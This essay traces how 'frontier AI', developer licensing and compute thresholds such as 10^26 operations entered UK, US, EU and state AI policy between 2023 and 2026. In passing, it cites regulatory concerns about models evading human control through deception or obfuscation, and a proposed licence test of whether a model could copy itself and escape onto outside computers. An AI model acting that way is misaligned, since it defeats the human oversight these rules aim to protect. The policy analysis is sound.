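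On 25 September the UK government published an introduction to its forthcoming summit at Bletchley Park, which used a different definition. *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Within three weeks, the government had gone from defining frontier AI by danger to defining it by capability relative to other models.

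This version is closer to the Frontier Model Forum's definition. The two have the same structure, and each compares a model with the most advanced existing ones. They also share the phrase "can perform a wide variety of tasks", though it is too common to prove much. The government acknowledged that it was building on definitions used by "various civil society and corporate actors", but didn't name any. This is reasonable evidence that the companies' definition was one of its sources.

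The officials changed the Forum's "exceed" to "match or exceed", which brought in the best models already on the market. *Frontier AI* (2023), a UK government discussion paper for the summit, therefore gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as examples. The summit also covered narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering, which Anderljung and colleagues had excluded from their category.

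Later documents made it easy to lose track of where the definition came from. The discussion paper's footnote cites only the government's own introduction, and GO-Science (2023), from the Government Office for Science, refers to "the government's chosen definition". On 1 November the governments at the summit, including those of the United States and China, put a close variant into the Bletchley Declaration, so a reader who began there would find a British source and might look no further.

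### Did OpenAI coin the term, and did industry set the agenda?

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society at University College London, wrote that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, asked for the source. He said the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, which had a few OpenAI co-authors "but predominantly others", and that he understood the term had been in use earlier. The exchange prompted Making Science Public, which reproduces it, to search for earlier uses of the term.

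The phrase was in print by 2018, so OpenAI did not coin it, but its staff helped create the regulatory meaning. In a later Lawfare article, some of the paper's authors wrote that they had "introduced the term" for highly capable models with potentially dangerous abilities. Infosecurity Magazine attributed the term to OpenAI alone, perhaps because OpenAI had also published the paper on its website.

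Stilgoe's criticism of the agenda doesn't depend on who coined the term. The summit concentrated on misuse and loss of control, and its organisers left misinformation, bias and job losses to other national and international processes. Stilgoe and the Ada Lovelace Institute thought this neglected important harms, and Stilgoe called the risks on the agenda "mostly imaginary".

The timing gives the charge some support. Officials began formal talks with other countries and leading AI companies in early September, before they published the summit's scope. The four official events meant to bring in a wider range of voices all took place in October, too late to affect the scope as first published. They were held with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade body techUK and the Royal Society. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, also held a roundtable with civil society groups,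 but the government's account doesn't include its date.

The narrow agenda has other plausible explanations. The taskforce's advisory board included the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser, whose jobs would lead them to worry about weapons and cyberattacks whatever the companies said. It also included Bengio and Christiano, who had their own concerns about losing control of AI. In its report, the taskforce argued for government testing because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework", which is not obviously what a company would want a regulator to conclude. The public record shows that companies had early access and that officials drew on definitions like theirs, but not that the companies chose the two dangers. Drafts of the scope document, with comments from the companies and from security officials, would be much better evidence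 of who did.

The government dropped "frontier" from the taskforce's name eight weeks after adding it, when it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023. In February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute and stopped monitoring societal risks such as misinformation and bias, as Fortune (2025) reported.

### From a description to a legal test

A company could not know for certain from any of the 2023 definitions whether a law applied to it. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that theirs was too imprecise for regulation. They suggested initially identifying the models by their use of a very large amount of training compute, but warned that better data and algorithms could also produce advanced capabilities. Lawmakers largely used compute thresholds, and later added tests of company size.

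Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed two days before the summit opened, used "dual-use foundation model" instead of "frontier" in its main definition, but the definition closely resembles the July paper's. The order names three dangerous abilities: helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. These are three of the paper's four examples, in the same sequence, and the order omits only disinformation. The order's phrase "through means of deception or obfuscation" also appears in the paper, with "and" in place of "or".

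A search for matches of five or more words misses that last resemblance, because only four words in a row are identical. It does find an eight-word match about a model "trained on broad data", but that is much weaker evidence, because Anderljung and colleagues were quoting an earlier Stanford definition of foundation models that the order's drafters could have used directly. The unusual phrase about deception and the matching examples make it likely that the drafters drew on the paper, though the phrase could also have reached both documents from a common source.

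California's SB 1047 had "frontier" in its full title in 2024, but its text used "covered model" as the legal category. SB 53 changed the category to "frontier model" a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a spending test for which developers it covered. Changes agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced that test with California's, which is based on revenue.

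| Document | Category | What brings a model or company into it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Dual-use foundation model | Tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and high performance at dangerous tasks. The initial reporting rule applied above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. |
| SB 53, California (September 2025) | Frontier model; large frontier developer | A foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. |
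| RAISE Act, New York, as passed (June 2025) | Frontier model; large developer | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs, with a separate rule for models derived from a frontier model. |
| RAISE Act, as agreed with the governor | Frontier model; large frontier developer | California's compute figure and $500 million revenue test. |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | Frontier provisions | Closely follows the state laws and bills. |

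When that last draft became the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, the term had been in state law for months, so congressional drafters did not need to get it from a company or from the 2023 paper.

*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares two ways to define "frontier". If it means the most capable models of the day, older models drop out of the category as the technology improves. If it means models above a certain level of danger, the category grows and eventually includes models far behind the state of the art. CSET noted that this second meaning is an odd use of the word but fits the reason for regulating. A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper, whether or not they are dangerous.

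Such figures can go out of date quickly. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a LawAI review of 69 terms for advanced AI, gives the example of American export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s. Officials set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second and had to update it six times within a decade.

The revenue test departs further from the 2023 paper, because a company's revenue doesn't measure what its model can do. The test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it also lets a company with $400 million in revenue avoid SB 53's heaviest duties even if it trains the same model as a company with $600 million.

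## What became of the proposal to license AI developers?

The term "frontier" took a little over two years to get from a research paper into California law. Licensing had a more famous start, when Sam Altman proposed it to the US Senate two months before that paper came out, but as of early December 2026 no American law required AI developers to hold a licence. An executive order and several bills included parts of the idea, and a senator revived the full proposal after Altman had turned against it.

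### The 2023 testimony

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records him suggesting "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models "above a threshold of capabilities". His written testimony, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023) and quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023), called for "licensing or registration requirements". This was softer because an agency can refuse a company a licence, whereas registration only requires the company to tell the government what it is doing.

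Under questioning, Altman dropped the softer option. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied. When John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for specific rules, Altman described an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. A model would in effect need government approval before release. It would have to pass set tests, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent experts would audit the results.

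He was vaguer about which models would need a licence. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for when AI got closer to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. On that account, OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4, its best model at the time, without a licence. Later in the hearing he said that training compute would be the easiest measure, but that he would prefer a list of capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents.

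The other two witnesses disagreed with each other. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out on new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and no new agency, though she agreed when Graham pressed her that some tools might need a licence. The only two companies at the hearing differed on licensing, so the industry had no common position on it.

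The transcript also records Blumenthal thanking OpenAI and IBM for meeting senators privately and "helping to guide what we're going to do". Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new agency. Altman said that he loved his current job, but OpenAI offered to recommend other people. The law firm Pillsbury counted Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported the idea of a federal AI agency that day.

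### OpenAI and Microsoft fill in the details

Six days later Altman and two OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It proposed an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. Projects would come under its authority if they passed a threshold of capability or resources such as compute. Companies and open-source projects below that threshold, they wrote, should be free of burdens such as licences and audits.

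*Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which Microsoft published on 25 May 2023, set out a licensing proposal in much more detail. A new agency would license highly capable models, which would run in data centres that were also licensed. Cloud companies would have to check who was using their machines for powerful AI, just as "know your customer" rules require banks to check who their clients are. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, so its support is not independent evidence that licensing was a good idea.

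A rule of this kind would suit a company that already owned large, secure data centres and sold space in them. It would suit open models much less well, because their developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) so that anyone can run the model on their own hardware. Microsoft may still have believed in the security benefits, since stolen weights were a real concern and a licensed building is easier to inspect than software.

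### The senators' version

On 8 September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley released a one-page framework for an AI law. Its first item was a proposal for an independent oversight body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models. Licences would depend on testing before deployment, risk management and incident reporting. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported licensing at the subcommittee's hearing four days later.

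The private meetings and Altman's testimony make it likely that OpenAI influenced the framework, but the senators departed from his proposal in three ways that OpenAI seems unlikely to have asked for. They gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that should need a licence, although Altman had told them that existing models should not. They also wanted licences for AI used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition, which had nothing to do with superintelligence. And they asked for strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff, to guard against regulatory capture and the revolving door between industry and government.

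The framework never became a licensing law, but other senators took up the idea. In April 2024 Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, two of them Republicans, published a framework that would require developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. It covered only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. Hawley and Blumenthal moved to mandatory testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would have required developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

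### What the executive order used instead

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 did not require AI developers to get a licence. Such a requirement would almost certainly have needed a new law from Congress. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies. Developers of the largest models had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results, but could then release the models without waiting for approval. This reporting requirement was closer to the "registration" in Altman's written testimony than to anything he told Graham or Kennedy.

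The order also told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. It cited Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, an earlier policy on hacking in which Trump had told the department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. Microsoft had proposed similar "know your customer" rules five months before Biden's order, and its blueprint may have helped to extend the checks to AI training. But the similarity is weak evidence of Microsoft's influence, because the checks themselves came from the 2021 order.

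### Who spoke at the hearings

Companies may influence senators less through particular proposals than through general beliefs about AI. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for this kind of influence in about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six "Oversight of AI" hearings, which Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, grouped statements of one to six lines into themes, and looked for ideas that industry witnesses voiced and senators repeated.

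Industry witnesses and senators often said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies had to lead it to protect American values. William Dally of Nvidia said the AI genie was already out of the bottle, an image Senator Booker had also used. Leach argues that these three beliefs made strong regulation look impossible or unpatriotic and drew attention away from present harms such as discrimination and energy use.

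The study is a useful record of how people talked, but it is weaker evidence of who influenced whom. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the study's list of witnesses labels only eight of the 21 purely as industry. Five more have a mixed or former industry label, including Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, who were not there to defend the companies. Elsewhere the paper counts ten industry representatives out of sixteen. The order of events is also a problem. Booker made his genie remark in the first hearing, before Dally made his in the third. Leach presents Durbin's praise for AI's "enormous" potential as a senator taking up the industry's view, but Durbin spoke before any witness at the first hearing. He may well have heard that view from companies earlier, but the transcripts can't show that.

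Licensing isn't one of Leach's themes, and it fits poorly with Leach's claim that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. Both men had proposed an agency that could withdraw a company's licence, which would do that, at least in principle. A sceptic could answer that proposing a distant and vaguely defined licence is an easy way to look responsible.

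### The economics of a licence

The usual alternative to a licence is to let companies release what they like and make them pay for any harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains when this fails. One case is when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, that the developer is worth $20 billion, and that a $500 million precaution would remove the risk. The precaution would prevent an expected $1 billion of damage, but the developer's own expected loss is only $200 million, so it has a financial reason to skip the precaution.

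Expected harm to society = 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

Expected cost to the developer = 0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million

The precaution is worth buying for society, since it costs half as much as the harm it prevents. But the developer would lose money on it, because the courts can't take more than the $20 billion it has. An agency can correct this by refusing a licence until the developer takes the precaution. Shavell also pointed out that companies often know more about their own risks than a regulator does, which is a reason to prefer liability. This was a serious problem for licensing in 2023, when nobody had agreed on tests that a safe model should pass. Without such tests, an agency can only guess or copy the companies' standards.

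The main objection to licensing is that it protects the companies that already have licences. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. If an application cost $20 million, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of that revenue on it, while a company with $100 million would spend 20%. In October 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, accused large companies of spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI.

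Altman answered by pointing to the threshold. He told the senators that a new law should not stop smaller companies, open-source models or small-scale research, which Leach reads as a familiar appeal to small business. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reports that he also said very few companies could train the most powerful models and that oversight should concentrate on them. If training a frontier model costs $500 million, a $20 million licence application adds only 4%, which any company able to pay for the training could afford. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have defended their own bill in a similar way. A statement in Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* says that tying the bill's duties to large research spending spares smaller innovators.

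This reply deals with the fee better than with the delay. While an agency spends six months reviewing a new company's first model, established companies keep selling their approved models. But they also have to wait for approval of each new model, and they may release several a year. Whether a licence helps the leading lab therefore depends on whether it earns more from the models it already sells or from the next one. Because models go out of date within months, licensing could easily leave the lab worse off.

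Open models raise a different problem, because an agency can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. It would have to be sure a model was safe before release, which in practice could mean refusing the licence. Romney and the three other senators therefore proposed tiers, so that a low-risk model could be licensed for open release and a riskier one only for vetted customers. That seems sensible for American developers, but it wouldn't cover weights published in a country that requires no licence, which was much the same as Dally's point about the genie.

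### Altman's reversal

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to Ted Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing on how to win the AI race. This time he said that requiring government approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He still accepted light federal regulation.

Altman's 2025 testimony is more naturally read as a change of mind, or at least of position, than as consistent with his 2023 proposal. He had proposed licences only for much more capable systems, and in 2025 he may have thought these were still too far off. But in January 2025 he had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence, the kind of system the licences were meant for. If anything, his own condition for licensing was closer to being met.

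There are several possible reasons. The Trump administration had revoked Biden's order and was hostile to new regulation. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open model in January, which made delay look riskier. OpenAI also had more products to release and more rivals. All of these could have contributed, and Altman's public statements don't show how much each one mattered.

By September 2026 the companies were asking for regulation again. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described a sudden appearance of agreement among AI chief executives, but the executives disagreed about what to support. OpenAI was the most supportive of talks in Cruz's committee. Anthropic was sceptical, as were Democrats and safety groups, who feared that the talks would let the industry police itself.

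These calls differed from the 2023 proposal, and much of the discussion that month concerned outside inspection. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes a "growing chorus" of policymakers, industry leaders and advocates who wanted it. Some of the companies' critics did not insist on a licence either. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition's letter asking Senate leaders for a federal law with, at a minimum, binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted much more. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that his bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry.

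### Permission returns in the 2026 bills

The bills before Congress in December 2026 use permission requirements in different ways. The table draws mainly on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Does the developer need approval to release it? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No, but the government could block a dangerous model |
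| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | It must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes |

If officials have the power to block a model, the developer can sell it unless they act in time, whereas licensing keeps it off the market until they approve it. An understaffed agency would therefore let dangerous models through if it relied on blocking, and hold up harmless ones if it relied on licensing.

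The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that evaluate AI models rather than the developers. Large developers would only have to register, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July version. Licensing evaluators gives the government some control over the quality of the tests without making it judge every model. It also creates a small market of approved firms, which will want to please developers if developers choose and pay them. Anthropic had suggested licensing evaluators in June but left this out of the draft bill that leaked in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft would arguably have made it legally harder than before to stop a dangerous release.

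Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of a package of AI safety measures, according to Targeted News Service. Of the three bills, it is the closest to what Altman described to Kennedy in 2023, which was permission before release and checks by outside experts. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach. That approach began with Trump's order of June 2026, under which reviews were voluntary, as Roll Call reported.

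### Where the idea came from

The idea of licensing AI predates Altman's proposal. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that would keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe. In 2023 Marcus also compared AI to drugs, and Graham compared it to nuclear power, so a senator who wanted a licensing system had several models to copy. Altman added the support of the best-known company in the field, which probably helped the idea a lot. Chief executives rarely ask for a regulator that could shut their company down, and Graham asked Altman directly why he was so willing.

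The case for Altman's influence is strongest for the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, whose sponsors had met OpenAI privately and questioned him in public less than four months earlier. It is much weaker for the MONITOR Act. Altman had called prior approval disastrous in 2025, so the bill can't be explained simply as OpenAI getting what it was then asking for. Schiff introduced the bill three days after Altman and Brockman published their call for standards, and his staff are unlikely to have written it in that time.

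*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) refers to companies in general. In it, the senator described four years of learning from experts, companies and researchers, many of them in California, and was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". But the suggestion he singled out as among the most promising was to place independent monitors inside the companies, which is different from licensing them.

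Other legislators have been more specific about their sources. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents his Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to a July 2026 statement by more than 1,300 AI company staff, including chief executives. For the MONITOR Act, an early draft or a memo from Schiff's office could show whether the idea for the licence came from the 2023 hearings, the administration's reviews or the much older example of the FDA.

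## Who proposed computing-power thresholds, and how were the numbers chosen?

In May 2023, Sam Altman told senators that training compute was the easiest way to decide which models should need a licence. He said the cut-off might have to fall as algorithms improved, but he didn't suggest a figure. Joe Biden set one in an executive order five months later, and the European Union, California and New York then wrote thresholds into law.

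The American figure, 10²⁶ operations, was public by June 2023, when the head of a research institute mentioned it to a House committee. No company executive is known to have proposed it earlier.

### Estimating training compute

A language model learns from text cut into tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. The usual estimate of training compute is:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of the model's adjustable parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the work done on each token. To predict it, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each. A model with a trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

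6 × 10¹² × (16.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁶ operations

A leading AI chip of 2023 could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips running for a little over three months. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the computation costs about $140 million.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, popularised the formula in 2020 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They also found that models get smoothly better at predicting text as developers use more compute, data and parameters. This finding is the main reason to think that compute is any guide to what a model can do. Kaplan later co-founded Anthropic.

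### Before the executive order

Company researchers helped make compute a standard measure of AI progress. In *AI and Compute*, a 2018 OpenAI post, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They urged early work on safety and misuse but did not propose a legal threshold.

Others turned the measure into a tool for governments. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, an academic, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments should build the capacity to monitor AI development. In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, worked out how inspectors might use records from AI chips to check whether someone had done a large training run. Shavit later joined OpenAI. Moves like this make it hard to separate the companies' ideas from the academics'.

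The closest forerunner of Biden's rule was a proposal by Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In April 2023, a month before Altman testified, Matheny suggested to the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Defense Department use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. Biden's order used the same law to require similar reports.

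On 22 June Matheny gave the House Science Committee example figures of more than 1,000 AI chips for a cluster, 10²⁶ operations for a training run and 100 billion parameters for a model. No frontier lab testified that day. According to Hendrix, the other witnesses were a venture capitalist, the head of Hugging Face, a Harvard researcher and the director of CSET, which Matheny had founded.

Matheny's figures look like round numbers rather than the results of one calculation. A thousand chips of the kind described above would need about eight years to do 10²⁶ operations, so a company would reach the cluster threshold long before the training threshold. OpenAI's GPT-3 had passed 100 billion parameters in 2020 with only about 3 × 10²³ training operations.

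Two weeks after that hearing, Anderljung and colleagues also gave 10²⁶ as an example of a possible threshold in the paper that gave "frontier AI" its regulatory meaning. They had probably been drafting it for months, so the order of publication doesn't show who thought of the number. OpenAI staff helped lead the paper, and the figure could have come from them, from RAND, or from unrecorded conversations among researchers.

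### 10²⁶ in the executive order

The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110 covered companies developing or planning to develop the largest models. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) describes information-sharing duties for cloud providers as well. The order's thresholds, 10²⁶ operations in general and 10²³ for biological models, were to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own definition.

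Owners of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report. That is about 100,000 of the 2023 chips, a hundred times as many as in Matheny's example. So if the White House took the idea from RAND, it changed at least one of the numbers.

No known public document explains why officials chose 10²⁶. One likely reason is that it exempted every model then on sale. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. Exempting existing models fits Altman's request that licensing not apply to them, and the argument by Anderljung and colleagues that the next generation was the one to worry about. But officials could also have chosen 10²⁶ without advice from either, because it was a round number somewhat above the GPT-4 figure.

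*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), written the month after Trump revoked the order, found no known model above 10²⁶ operations. While the order was in force, however, at least one model exceeded its lower biological threshold. EvolutionaryScale used about 10²⁴ operations to train ESM3, a protein model it released in June 2024.

### 10²⁵ in Europe

The European Commission did explain, in a question-and-answer document on the AI Act, that the EU chose 10²⁵ to capture the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, because nobody yet understood well enough what such models could do. European negotiators therefore set out to cover models that Biden's order exempted. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the EU also attached more extensive requirements to its lower figure.

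The Commission's 2021 proposal had no compute threshold. Negotiators added one in late 2023, but no known public record shows who first suggested 10²⁵. The Commission's explanation doesn't settle that, because it would be a good defence of the number whoever had proposed it.

Under the Act, a model above the 10²⁵ threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but a European developer can argue that its model does not. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as risky or change the threshold.

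### The states and Congress

California almost certainly took its number from Biden's order. Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, a little over three months after Biden signed the order. The bill and the order share 14 consecutive words, including "a quantity of computing power greater than". The same 14 words appear in SB 53, which Newsom signed after the order had been revoked.

In their June 2025 report, the experts Newsom had commissioned to advise on frontier AI judged compute the most attractive of the measures based on a model's cost, but thought that legislators should usually combine it with others. Their view supports SB 53's use of both compute and revenue, but it doesn't explain why the compute threshold should be 10²⁶ and not, say, 3 × 10²⁵.

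| Rule | Figure | Published reason for the figure | Known models above it at adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10²⁶ | None known | None |
| EU AI Act (June 2024) | 10²⁵ | To cover the most advanced models of the time | GPT-4, probably Gemini, and a few others |
| SB 53, California (September 2025) | 10²⁶ | None known; wording matches the order | A few, including xAI's Grok 3 |
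| RAISE Act, New York (December 2025) | 10²⁶ | None known; final text follows California | A few, including xAI's Grok 3 |

In Congress, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used 10²⁶ in their 2025 bill on mandatory testing. Anthropic's June 2026 framework used the lower European figure. CSIS counted about six times as many models above that figure as above 10²⁶, so Anthropic was proposing a much broader threshold than the states had adopted, although its spending and revenue tests would have exempted some developers. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act emphasised another measure, a developer's research spending.

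### RAND and its funders

In late 2023 Politico published a series of stories about a network of researchers who were shaping American AI policy, many of them funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy. If Politico was right, the companies' critics should have been watching these researchers instead of the companies.

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised the December story about RAND in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Politico, RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4 of the order, which contains the reporting rule. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, saying that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

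Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to the Senate that autumn. The official was Jeff Alstott, whose first recommendation in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) concerned large computing clusters. The match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Alstott testified on 19 September, only six weeks before Biden signed the order. By then, RAND may have been publicly recommending what it had already sent to the White House, or what it knew officials were planning. Matheny's April testimony is better evidence because it came six months before the order.

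RAND may also have contributed to the order's rule on foreign customers of cloud companies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described the rule as an early form of "know your customer" for compute. In June 2023, a month after Microsoft's blueprint, Matheny recommended putting such checks into the government's own cloud contracts.

Cruz's larger claim was that RAND had served the big AI companies. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in one year for work on risks from advanced AI, and that Matheny was a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board. Matheny had already left the trust in December 2023, nine months before Cruz wrote, but he was a member while officials were drafting the order. That was a conflict of interest, even though the trust's members hold no shares in Anthropic.

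The letter also wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm of these AI companies". Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. However, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and that he moved the stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025.

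The newspaper obtained records showing that Matheny, while working at the White House in 2021 and 2022, had hired Ben Buchanan from CSET under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Buchanan helped design export controls on AI chips and later became Biden's special adviser on AI. He told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

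The records show who hired and paid whom, but they are weak evidence that Buchanan was working for Anthropic. The newspaper's main evidence of a shared agenda is a 2025 letter in which Anthropic defended the chip controls, more than two years after the Biden administration introduced the first of them. Anthropic may have supported the controls without having had anything to do with creating them.

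Politico's October story was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy funded it, and Matheny sat on its board. Critics thought the fellows would lead officials to focus on distant catastrophes and favour rules that suited the leading labs. Horizon has denied directing its fellows' work. Nothing in the public record connects a particular fellow with the 10²⁶ figure.

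RAND is nonetheless the best-documented source of the reporting rule. Its chief executive had publicly proposed the rule, under the same law, months before the order, and RAND and its critics agree that it advised the White House on the order. No comparable evidence exists for OpenAI or Anthropic. But officials may have already decided on a reporting rule and gone to RAND for the details, in which case RAND supplied the wording and perhaps the numbers, but not the policy. The drafts that would show whether this happened remain private.

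There are reasons to doubt that Anthropic got its way through RAND. Matheny founded CSET with a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed. It seems more likely that the foundation funded people who already shared its worries than that it or Anthropic gave them their opinions. Such funding still has an effect, because it makes some researchers available when a White House official wants a draft quickly, while others have no staff to write one. A duty to report only the very largest training runs was also an odd way to protect the leading labs, since they were the companies that would have to report. Cruz could reply that a light reporting rule makes it easier to introduce a heavier one later.

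### Does compute measure the right thing?

Few if any people defend training compute as a good measure of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls it a "very imperfect proxy for risk", because compute only roughly predicts capability, which only roughly predicts harm. The debate is about whether compute is good enough for choosing which models to examine more closely.

Algorithms are the most obvious problem. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If so, a result that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would have taken an eighth of that two years later:

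10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵

By the time Newsom signed SB 53, a developer could therefore have trained a model as good as one trained at the order's threshold while using far less computing power than the new law's threshold.

One real example is V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so the smaller number goes into the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. The following month DeepSeek released a reasoning model built on V3 that competed with some of the best American systems.

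Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. California's SB 53 counts the compute used for this, so moving work into that stage does not by itself avoid its threshold. The law doesn't count the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions. A trillion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10¹² operations for each token it writes. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers instead of 100, the answer takes a hundred times as much compute and may be far better, but the training compute stays the same.

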